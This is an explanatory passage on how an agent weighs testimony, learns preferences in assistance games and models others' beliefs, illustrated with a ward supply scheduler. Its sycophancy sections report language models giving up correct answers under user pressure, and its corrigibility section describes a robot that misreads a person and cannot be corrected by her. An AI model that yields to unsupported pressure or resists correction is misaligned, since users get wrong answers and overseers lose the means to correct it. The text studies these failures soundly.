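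The scheduler first has to interpret what she said, and it takes her to mean that the ward can last until Thursday without a delivery. This is the proposition it already has a credence in. It then has to weigh the source by estimating how likely she would be to say this if it were true and if it were false. Suppose she is as reliable as the shelf sensor, and says "enough" with probability 0.9 when the stock is sufficient and 0.2 when it is not.

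The third step is to update the credence by Bayes' rule. This is easiest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The scheduler multiplies its old odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio:

new odds = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.2) = 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75

new credence = 6.75 / 7.75 ≈ 0.87

Finally, the scheduler chooses again. Her answer has raised the credence as far as the sensor's "full" reading did, so Thursday is again worth about +2.3 and the scheduler switches to it. The margin is small. If the scheduler had already promised a porter that the van would come on Wednesday, and breaking the promise would lose more than 2.3, it should keep to Wednesday.

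The possibility that she misunderstood the question can change which plan is best. Suppose there is one chance in five that she thought it was about today and would then certainly have said "enough". The probability that she says "enough" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 when the stock suffices and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36 when it does not. Her answer raises the credence that the stock suffices only to 0.79. Sending the van on Thursday therefore has an expected value of −2.4, so it should still go on Wednesday.

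### How much the source is worth

Thursday is the better day once the odds exceed 5 to 1. The scheduler starts from odds of 1.5 to 1, so one report can change its plan only if the report's likelihood ratio is above 3.3. The table shows how hearing "enough" from each of four managers would affect the scheduler.

| Manager | Says "enough" if stock suffices | Says "enough" if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New credence | Value of Thursday |
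|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.87 | +2.3 |
| Less careful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.82 | −0.9 |
| Always reassuring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | −14 |
| Anxious | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.94 | +6.3 |

The anxious manager is wrong half the time when there is plenty of stock, but her "enough" is the strongest evidence because she almost never says it when stock is short. A single score for how often someone is right would not show this. The scheduler could estimate how often she says "enough" when stock is plentiful and when it is short by comparing her past answers with what the porters found on the shelves.

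Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if they don't all come from the same source. Suppose the less careful manager says "enough", which raises the scheduler's credence to 0.82 but leaves the van on Wednesday. A nurse then says "enough" too. If she counted the shelves herself and is as reliable as the manager, the scheduler multiplies its odds by 3 again. Its credence rises to 0.93, and Thursday is worth 5.9. But if she is only repeating what the manager told her, she would have said "enough" whether or not it was true, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.82. A scheduler that treats her as a second witness will wrongly postpone the delivery.

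Often an agent can't tell whether a second report is independent or repeats the first. If there is an even chance that the nurse is repeating the manager, the likelihood ratio of her report is 0.95 / 0.65, or about 1.5. That raises the credence to 0.87, just enough to change the decision to Thursday. It would be worth asking her how she knows.

### Facts, wishes and arguments

So far the manager has supplied evidence about the world. She might instead say, "I'd rather borrow dressings for a night than unload a van on Wednesday." This helps the scheduler judge how bad a shortage would be for her, though it reveals little about the shelves. Or she might say, "You've counted me twice. The nurse was only passing on my message, and your own log shows that." Here she is pointing out a flaw in the scheduler's reasoning, without adding any new fact about the ward or her wishes.

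An agent that treats all three remarks as evidence about the stock will mishandle two of them. Her wish should change the agent's utilities, and her argument should make it redo its calculation.

### Learning what a person wants

The scheduler's utility function has so far been fixed, with a shortage at −50. An assistance game drops that assumption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both players do and on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot has credences about it and revises them as it watches her act. (The robot is not supposed to acquire her tastes. If it learns that she wants coffee, it should help her get coffee, not want some itself.)

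In the delivery case, suppose the scheduler thinks a shortage is equally likely to cost 50 or 10. The expected cost is 30, so at the original credence of 0.6 Thursday is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. The scheduler then hears that the manager would rather borrow dressings, and raises the probability of the lower cost to 0.9. The expected cost falls to 14 and Thursday is now worth 0.4, so the plan changes even though the scheduler has learned nothing about the shelves.

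Both players gain if the robot knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches her, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a staple is worth 0.52 to her and a paperclip 0.48, and the robot doesn't know at the start which she prefers. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she probably has a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does best by choosing her action partly to inform the robot, and a robot that assumes people simply do what is best for the task will misinterpret it.

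Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that such a misreading can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, the person's next block must go at the side if she wants the first shape, but can go at the side or on top if she wants the second. A robot that reads her literally expects someone who wants the second shape to choose each move half the time, so it treats a side block as only twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. If the robot began with a credence below one third in the first shape, it still favours the second after she places a side block. If she wants the first shape, she therefore has no move at that point that will stop the robot from building the second.

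The remedy is the reasoning by which a listener infers "not all" from "some". A person who wanted the second shape and knew the robot was watching would put her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning works in a single step for a class of games in which both players can work out independently which action stands for which goal. Critics have pointed out that such robots rely on the person actually choosing her actions as signals.

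The scheduler can become just as unresponsive to what it is told. With a likelihood ratio of 4.5, the original manager can get it to move the van only if its prior credence is at least 0.53. A designer who wants the agent to act on what people tell it has to check that its starting beliefs allow this.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. A standard reinforcement-learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did better with a network that learned to predict the goal and the human's next action,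 and a search procedure that used these predictions to plan. With a simulated human, this assistant built about a quarter of the house. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

Its users communicated by placing and breaking blocks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversation. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The agent uses these weighted hypotheses to decide whether to act or to ask first. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", the agent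 satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when given examples of other users, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask. Another language model played the user in these tests, so the result may not hold for people, who are less consistent.

Assistance games leave out much of what happens when people discuss what they want. The basic game has one human, but a hospital has many, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that several humans with different interests may gain by misleading the robot. The basic game also treats the human's preferences as settled. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets them change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so nothing the robot says can affect them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025)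 objects that the usual versions cannot represent preferences that evolve during a dialogue. A manager who had never thought of a half-delivery might prefer it once somebody suggested it, or she might give up a preference because of a good objection. The robot in the standard game can find out what she wants, but can't discuss with her whether she has good reason to want it.

### Arguments that bring no new facts

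The manager's remark "You've counted me twice" is awkward for the simple Bayesian picture because it points out a consequence of what the scheduler already has on record. The scheduler's log shows that the nurse forwarded the manager's message, so the nurse's report should have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence should be 0.82, not 0.93.

Standard probability theory assumes that an agent has worked out all such consequences in advance. It requires credence 1 in every logical truth, and it forbids giving a statement more credence than anything that follows from it. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Let E be the statement "if the log is right, the nurse's report adds nothing". E is a matter of logic, given how the scheduler models its sources, so P(E) = 1 and P(E | H) = 1 for any hypothesis H. Bayes' rule then gives

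P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

and the argument changes nothing. For an ideal agent this is correct, because an ideal agent would never have counted the manager twice. For the scheduler it is a disaster. Bayes' rule takes the old credence as its starting point and carries any error in it forward.

A designer could give the scheduler a credence that its own calculation contains a mistake and let her remark raise it. This could usefully prompt the scheduler to check the log again, but the scheduler would still be treating her argument as testimony, weighted by how often she is right about such things. If the log shows that the message came from her, the objection holds even if an unreliable colleague raises it, and once the scheduler has checked the log, it doesn't have to rely on anyone's word. So the agent needs to be able to follow an argument and redo the part of the calculation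 it affects, in addition to having a rule for weighing reports.

Experiments suggest that language models can improve their beliefs without outside information. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on artificial texts and found that their degrees of belief were inconsistent with one another. Training the models further on texts they had generated themselves gradually made their beliefs more coherent. This resembles someone thinking through what she already believes, but the models needed retraining, whereas the scheduler has to make its correction during a conversation.

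### What language models learn from a person's choices

Researchers infer a language model's beliefs from its answers, because it has no table of credences to inspect. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There were 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to compute the exact Bayesian answer.

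This program, the Bayesian Assistant, chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the models hardly improved. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51%, while Meta's Llama 3 70B improved more, from 45 to 58%. Human participants who took the assistant's role went from 39 to 47%, so people also fall short of exact Bayesian updating.

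Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. The models' accuracy after five rounds rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the correct answers instead raised it only to 53–62%. An assistant that is always right from the first round cannot have worked out the user's preferences from evidence, so it gives no example of doing so. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses show which conclusion the evidence supports at each stage, even when that conclusion is false.

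The training also helped with tasks the models had not been trained on. Their accuracy on hotel recommendations rose from 36–41% to 59–66%, and they also improved on a shopping task with real products. When the users were real people, the original models did well after a single round, apparently because most travellers want cheap flights, but they still did not learn much about each user.

In these experiments, the models learn what somebody wants from choices rather than from statements. The models are also no longer new, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models trained to reason at length would need the same training. But a related weakness may affect how models use any evidence in a conversation. *Everything Is Prediction*, a survey of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that language models only partly pass the tests that a true Bayesian predictor must pass, because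 their predictions depend on the order in which they see examples. The order in which the manager and the nurse speak should make no difference to the scheduler.

### Giving in and being corrected

When a user insists on a false claim, a language model often abandons a correct answer and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy. A model could avoid it by never changing its mind, but then no one could correct its mistakes. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore requires a model to keep its answer when the user adds pressure but no information, and to change it when the evidence changes. *BASIL* (2025) also tests whether a model changes its beliefs by the right amount, using Bayes' rule as the standard. Across several models and three tasks, it found that sycophancy significantly increased errors mostly in models that already changed their beliefs too much.

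In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work. The models followed credible sources much more often than the user, and more often still if the prompt stated that the source had usually been right before. But they followed the user's unsupported claim more often than the same claim from a neutral third party. It made little difference whether the models believed the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. This suggests that the models give the user's word too much weight as evidence, and counts against the common view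 that they agree mainly to please.

In other tests, models responded to claims that should carry almost no weight. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) covers 17,276 conversations with eight models. Users who merely repeated themselves got the model to adopt their view 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than those who used fallacies or emotional appeals. Repetition adds little evidence, much like the nurse's second-hand report, because people who believe something will usually say it again when asked. The kind of question mattered far more than the user's tactic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text. A bare statement of the wrong answer swayed them in 57.9% of cases, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for social pressure. This result is hard to reconcile with the sensible ranking of sources that Shapira and colleagues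 found, though the models and the wording were different.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured good and bad changes of mind separately in four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, the user replied that he thought it was something else and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with supporting evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

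| Model | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer, given a reference note | Corrects it, given the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. All four models also failed to correct many errors. On questions about common misconceptions, they corrected at most 17% of their wrong answers after reading a reference note drawn from Wikipedia.

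One of the four sets consists of mathematical problems, and its notes were worked solutions. A worked solution comes closest to an argument, because a model that follows the steps can work out that its answer was wrong. When the solution was presented as a reference note, the models corrected between 67% and 90% of their errors. But they may have copied the result without following the steps. Every model corrected fewer errors when the solution was presented as the user's opinion, with Gemma's rate falling from 76% to 52%, and the source should not have mattered if the models had followed the steps.

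Ma and colleagues found that training tends to raise or lower a model's good and bad changes of mind together. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure made it abandon right answers 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test, but also lowered its rate of correcting wrong ones by about 50 points. Training it to accept evidence on the mathematical problems raised corrections by 15 points, but also made it give in to pressure 12 points more often.

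Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger models. In half of their test questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim it then received was correct. Across all the questions, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a credible source's answer 98% of the time, while Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead, even though Opus 5 also ignored most claims from credible sources, some of which would have corrected it. Instructing models to resist the user also made them less likely to follow credible sources. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections.

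Ma and colleagues trained models on both kinds of example at once, which helped only partly. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, resistance to pressure and openness to evidence did not both improve. Three of those seven involved Qwen3, which had given in to pressure least often before this training.

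## Modelling what other agents think

To weigh what the ward manager says, the scheduler has to consider what she had the chance to see. Suppose that on Monday night, while she is off shift, porters move most of the ward's dressings from the storeroom to a cupboard in the treatment room and log the move. On Tuesday morning she looks at the storeroom shelves. The scheduler asks whether Wednesday's delivery can wait until Thursday, and she answers, "No, we're almost out." She is sincere and has good reason to believe this, but there is no shortage.

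The porters' log has raised the scheduler's credence that the stock will last to 0.95, which makes Thursday worth 7. If she is as reliable as before, she reports a shortage with probability 0.1 when there is enough stock and 0.8 when there isn't. If the scheduler takes her report at face value, the odds that the stock will last are divided by 8. The credence falls to 0.70, Thursday is worth −7.8, and the van makes a needless trip. But if she hasn't heard about the move, she would report a shortage however many boxes the cupboard holds, so the likelihood ratio of her report is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.95. The scheduler doesn't have to be certain about what she knows: if it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she hasn't heard, her report lowers its credence only to 0.94, and Thursday is still worth 6.5.

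The scheduler also needs a model of her mind to find a reason she could accept. If it replies that its records show plenty of stock, she will conclude that the records are out of date, because she has just seen bare shelves. It could instead tell her that the porters moved thirty boxes to the treatment room last night, which explains what she saw and which she can check by opening a cupboard. The scheduler also needs to consider what she thinks it believes. If it says only that the delivery can wait, she will assume it doesn't understand how empty the shelves are and tell it again, more firmly. It can avoid this by acknowledging that the storeroom is nearly empty before it mentions the cupboard.

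### Inferring beliefs and aims from actions

The scheduler cannot observe what the manager believes, but it can observe some of what she does. Inverse planning is a way of working back from a person's actions to the beliefs and aims behind them. It assumes that she chose the action because it made sense to her, and uses Bayes' rule to favour the combinations of belief and aim under which she would probably have chosen it:

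P(belief, aim | action) ∝ P(action | belief, aim) × P(belief, aim)

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2011 work by Baker and Saxe for this Bayesian approach to theory of mind, alongside recursive and neural approaches.

Suppose the scheduler learns that the manager has phoned the next ward to borrow dressings. The manager may believe that her ward is almost out, or she may know about the cupboard. She may want enough for tonight, or a full storeroom for Thursday's inspectors.

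| What she believes | What she wants | Credence before the call | Chance that she would phone | Credence after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost out | Enough for tonight | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Almost out | A full storeroom | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Plenty in the cupboard | Enough for tonight | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Plenty in the cupboard | A full storeroom | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The phone call raises the probability that she doesn't know about the cupboard from 0.70 to 0.93, but gives almost no evidence about what she wants. If the scheduler had told her about the cupboard before she phoned, the call would have raised the probability that she wants a full storeroom from 0.2 to 0.86. An agent that held her beliefs fixed and inferred only her aims, or the reverse, would often misread her.

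### Models inside models

While the scheduler works out what the manager thinks, she may also be working out what it thinks. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends a standard planning method, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to agents that model each other. A POMDP describes an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. It lists the possible states, the actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent might observe and what reward it gets. The agent keeps a credence for each state, updates it after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time.

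In a POMDP, other agents appear only as noise. To the scheduler, boxes would simply vanish from shelves now and then, and it could never learn who moves them or why. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP instead includes a model of the other agent in each state: what she believes, what she wants, what she can do and what she can observe. If her model includes a model of the first agent, the models nest. For two agents, *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the set of interactive states IS at each level l as

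IS₀ = S

ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁

where S is the set of physical states, M is the set of possible models of the other agent at the level below, and × means every combination of the two. At level 0 the scheduler has credences only about physical facts such as the stock. At level 1 it also has credences about what the manager believes about the stock and what she wants. At level 2 it allows for her having a view of what the scheduler believes. It needs this level to foresee that she will repeat herself if it seems not to have understood.

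After each step, the scheduler works out what the manager would have done under each model of her and compares this with what it observed. It then works out what she would have observed and how she would have revised her beliefs, which lets the method track false beliefs. For example, a model in which the manager was off shift contains no observation of the porters, so her beliefs in that model never include the cupboard.

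Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can observe or change another's beliefs directly. An agent can only change something the other agent can observe, and predict how she will update her beliefs in response. This avoids the problem in Cohen and Perrault's planner, where a speaker could set some of the hearer's beliefs just by informing her.

Their rule for predicting actions divides the probability equally among the actions that are best for the other agent, given her beliefs and aims, and gives every other action zero. If the manager even once takes a slightly worse action, the scheduler will permanently rule out the correct model of her. A softer rule, like the one for speakers in the Rational Speech Acts model, makes better actions more likely without excluding the rest.

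Each further level requires much more computation. If the scheduler considers M models at every level, a problem at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is about 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving ordinary POMDPs that have a time limit, and no procedure can solve all of those without a limit. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the memory needed also grows exponentially with the number of agents. The paper reports that an earlier method found good plans for an agent dealing with four others when the problem had no special structure to exploit, but a hospital ward has more staff than that.

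More computing power would not remove every limit. An agent that reasons to level 2 may fail to predict someone who reasons to level 3. An agent with no limit on its level of reasoning would have to model the other's model of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that this leads to an impossibility result closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### What a message is worth

In practice, the nesting can stop at the level where an agent has no further information. *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2001) uses this finite nesting to calculate whether a message is worth sending. In the paper's example, two robots survey an area together. An observation point worth 2 lies near the first robot, and one worth 4 lies near the second. Reaching the nearer point costs a robot 1, and reaching the farther one costs 2. The first robot tries to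 maximise the total value of the observations minus its own cost.

Trees stand between the second robot and the better point, and the first robot thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that the second can see past them. The first robot also knows that the second has no information about what the first will do, so it models the second as giving each of the first robot's possible actions the same probability. The nested models end at this level. On these assumptions, the second robot will go to the better point if it can see it and otherwise stay where it is. The first robot should therefore go to the better point itself, an action worth 4 − 2 = 2.

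If the first robot tells its partner about the point, and the partner understands and believes the message, the partner will go there. The first robot can then take the point nearby, and the result is worth 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. So the message is worth 3. If the first robot had been sure that its partner could see the point, its plan would have been worth 5 anyway and the message would have been worth nothing. The scheduler's sentence about the cupboard has a value for the same reason, and would have none if the manager had moved the boxes herself. (The method counts only what the speaker gains, so a useful falsehood can score as well as a useful truth.)

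### Simulating an agreement

If two agents each try to predict the other, the manager's choice depends on what she expects the scheduler to do, which depends on what it expects her to do, and so on. People manage to coordinate without working through these layers of prediction. In *How could we make a social robot?*, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater (2023) argues that they do this by asking what "we" should do. Each person works out what the two would agree on if they could discuss it, then does their own part. Chater calls this virtual bargaining, since nobody actually bargains.

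He supports the idea with an experiment by Jennifer Misyak and colleagues, in which two players see three closed boxes. Each box holds either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them both many points. The sender knows what is in each box but can communicate only by placing one token on one box. The receiver then decides which boxes to open. When both know there is one banana, senders put the token on it. When both know there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The players were anonymous and got a new partner on every trial, so no pair could have developed the signal by practice. Chater argues that players switch because they would have agreed to do so beforehand, since it wins two bananas instead of one.

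The meaning of the token therefore depends on common knowledge, which is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. If the receiver may open only one box, senders go back to marking a banana. If the sender knows there are two bananas but knows the receiver doesn't, senders mark the scorpion much less often. On the ward, the scheduler's message "use the other supply until Thursday" would fail in the same way if the manager had never heard of another supply. Chater suggests that people treat what they know as common knowledge by default and leave out whatever they can tell is private. To leave it out, they have to work out what the other person hasn't seen, so virtual bargaining reduces the need for nested models but still requires theory of mind.

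Modelling what others think would be harder for an artificial agent than for a person. People can assume that others reason much as they do, because they share a biology and much of their upbringing, but a designer would have to build or train that common ground into a machine. The machine would also need a theory of what people agree on when their interests conflict, and Chater admits that game theory does not provide an adequate one. Even the sale of a single item raises deep difficulties if neither side knows how much the other values it.

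In virtual bargaining, as in an exchange of reasons, each party looks for something both could accept. But people also accept bargains because of the other side's status or power, and Chater expects a realistic simulation to include such things. A scheduler that simulates a bargain can therefore correctly predict that the manager would give in to the pharmacy without finding out whether the pharmacy is right.

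### False-belief tests of language models

Chater doubted that language models do any of this, and said that they don't attempt to communicate at all. But his examples came from GPT-3, and later models did well on the classic test of theory of mind. Psychologists devised the test in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In a well-known version, Sally puts an object away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who doesn't yet separate Sally's belief from the facts will name the object's new location.

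In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's models did very well on such stories, and some researchers concluded that theory of mind might have emerged in them without anyone planning it. Published stories could have been in the training data, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-old children do.

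Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that removed the false belief, and models often failed on the altered versions. In the ward, a similar change would give the treatment-room cupboard a glass door that the manager walks past on her way in. She would then know where the boxes are, but a model that has learned the usual pattern of such stories may still answer that she doesn't. The benchmark paper *ToMBench* (2024) compares this suspected cause to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. Another benchmark paper, *FANToM* (2023), reports that models also did worse than people on broader tests at the time, although worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped them.

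A model that can represent beliefs may still fail an altered story because it hasn't worked out that people can see through glass, which is a fact about the world rather than about minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 analysis that attributed many errors on Ullman's tasks to weak world models of this kind. A model may also get a standard story right by following a familiar pattern rather than by representing beliefs.

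### Tracking a belief inside a model

One way around this problem is to look at how a model arrives at a right answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this with simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if the character couldn't have seen it being filled. The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3 70B and 80 stories for which it gave the correct answer.

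Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two related stories and copied part of its internal activity from the run on the other story into the run on the original. In the original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". In the other story, the right answer is the drink that comes first, which is tea. When they copied activity from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity evidently stood for something like "the first drink mentioned", which in the original story was beer. When they copied activity from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then it had replaced the position with the word.

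From a series of such swaps, they reconstructed the procedure. The model gives each character, container and drink a label for its position in the story and stores the labels together where the drink is mentioned. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the matching set, gets the drink's label from it, and uses that label to look up the drink. If the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookup adds information about Carla's actions to what the model treats as Bob's knowledge. The researchers call each of these lookups a lookback.

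This is good evidence against the Clever Hans explanation, at least for stories like these. If the model were only matching a familiar plot, swapping a position label would not have changed the answer in the way the procedure predicts. But we can learn little from the experiment about how models fail, since it included only right answers. The stories also stated outright who could see whom, whereas Ullman's alterations require a model to infer it. And the procedure deals only with who saw what, not with aims, so it covers half of what inverse planning is meant to recover.

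### Predicting someone and acting on the prediction

A model that can state what somebody believes might still ignore that belief when choosing what to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they don't check for this. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them functional theory of mind. Psychologists can test people for the first and assume the second, because people who predict what somebody will do usually act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models.

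In one experiment, models played a hundred rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would average 1 point per round less than the best possible result. Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet fell short by 0.97 points per round. Playing the winning reply to its own predictions would have reduced the shortfall to 0.05. Playing all three moves equally often makes no sense against an opponent that has played "rock" fifty times in a row, although it is the safest policy against an unknown one.

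Telling a model what the opponent was about to do didn't fully solve the problem. Llama 3 70B still fell short by 0.24 when it had this information, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the game. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason at length, fell short by only 0.07 but correctly predicted just 64% of the opponent's moves when asked. So doing well on either kind of test does not guarantee doing well on the other.

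The experiment supports the claim that benchmarks should test behaviour as well as answers. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind, since an opponent that always plays "rock" has no beliefs worth modelling, and the learning program did well by remembering which moves had worked. Riemer and colleagues accept that functional theory of mind, as they define it, doesn't require an explicit model of anyone's mind. Such an ability may be enough to win games, but an agent that has learned only which replies stop the manager from complaining cannot tell her what she has overlooked.

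*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on tasks where what a partner knows does matter. Several agents in a simulated house have to complete a joint task, such as putting objects in the right places. Each has private information, may be unable to enter some rooms, and can send only a few messages. Afterwards the researchers ask each agent what another one knows. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everybody had all the information, so a failure when information is private is more likely to come from poor handling of who knows what than from trouble moving around the house.

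On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45% of the questions about partners' knowledge correctly. These figures exaggerate the gap because the first requires three successes in a row. Averaged over single attempts, Google's Gemini Pro still completed only 7% of tasks but answered 63% of the questions correctly. But Juneja and colleagues had generated these tasks largely from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard half, models were not always better at reporting partners' beliefs than at using them. Gemini Pro completed 39% of tasks and answered only 28% of the questions correctly, whereas OpenAI's o3 completed 13% and answered 34%.

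The researchers attributed 93% of the failures they sampled to problems with sharing and using information, such as keeping back a fact that a partner needed or messaging the wrong agent. The scheduler would make the first mistake if it correctly inferred that the manager didn't know about the cupboard and then moved the delivery to Thursday without telling her.

### Planning from someone else's point of view

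An agent with the right information may still make a bad plan because it cannot plan well. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates poor planning from wrong information in a task close to the scheduler's. Five people have to fit five meetings into sixteen time slots. Each slot in a person's calendar is free, holds an appointment that can move at a penalty, or holds one that cannot move. Everyone announces their calendar. Two of them then learn that an appointment they had listed as movable cannot move, and either the whole group or only one other person hears about it.

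The model reads the whole story. In one test, it has to state what each person now believes about all the calendars. In another, it has to produce the cheapest plan according to one person's information, even if that plan would fail in reality because the information is out of date. In a third, the researchers tell the model what the person believes and ask only for the plan. An answer about beliefs counts as right only if all 80 calendar entries are right, and a plan only if it is feasible and no other plan is cheaper.

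| Model | Beliefs right | Best plan, working from the story | Best plan, given the correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 89% | 91% |

Claude stated every belief correctly but often missed the best plan. Much of the problem was ordinary planning rather than a failure to use what it knew about other people, because Claude still missed the best plan 19% of the time when it was given the beliefs (last column). GPT-6.1 Sol did no better when it was given the correct beliefs.

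Yin and colleagues also tested models on household tasks, where people move objects and see only some of what others do. Claude was wrong about 36% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same because the person had seen nothing new, compared with 8% of those that should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite pattern, with 4% and 16%. The first kind of error would hurt the scheduler, which has to remember that the manager's belief about where the dressings are hasn't changed since Monday.

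A correct decision turned out to be poor evidence that an agent had modelled the other person correctly. The smallest language model, Qwen3.5-4B, correctly named where a person would look for an object in 145 cases, and in every case it was wrong about at least one of the other beliefs. It needed to get only one belief right to answer that question, but the others could come up next in an exchange of reasons. For example, a scheduler might correctly predict that the manager will look in the storeroom, yet be unable to answer when she asks why nobody told the night nurse.

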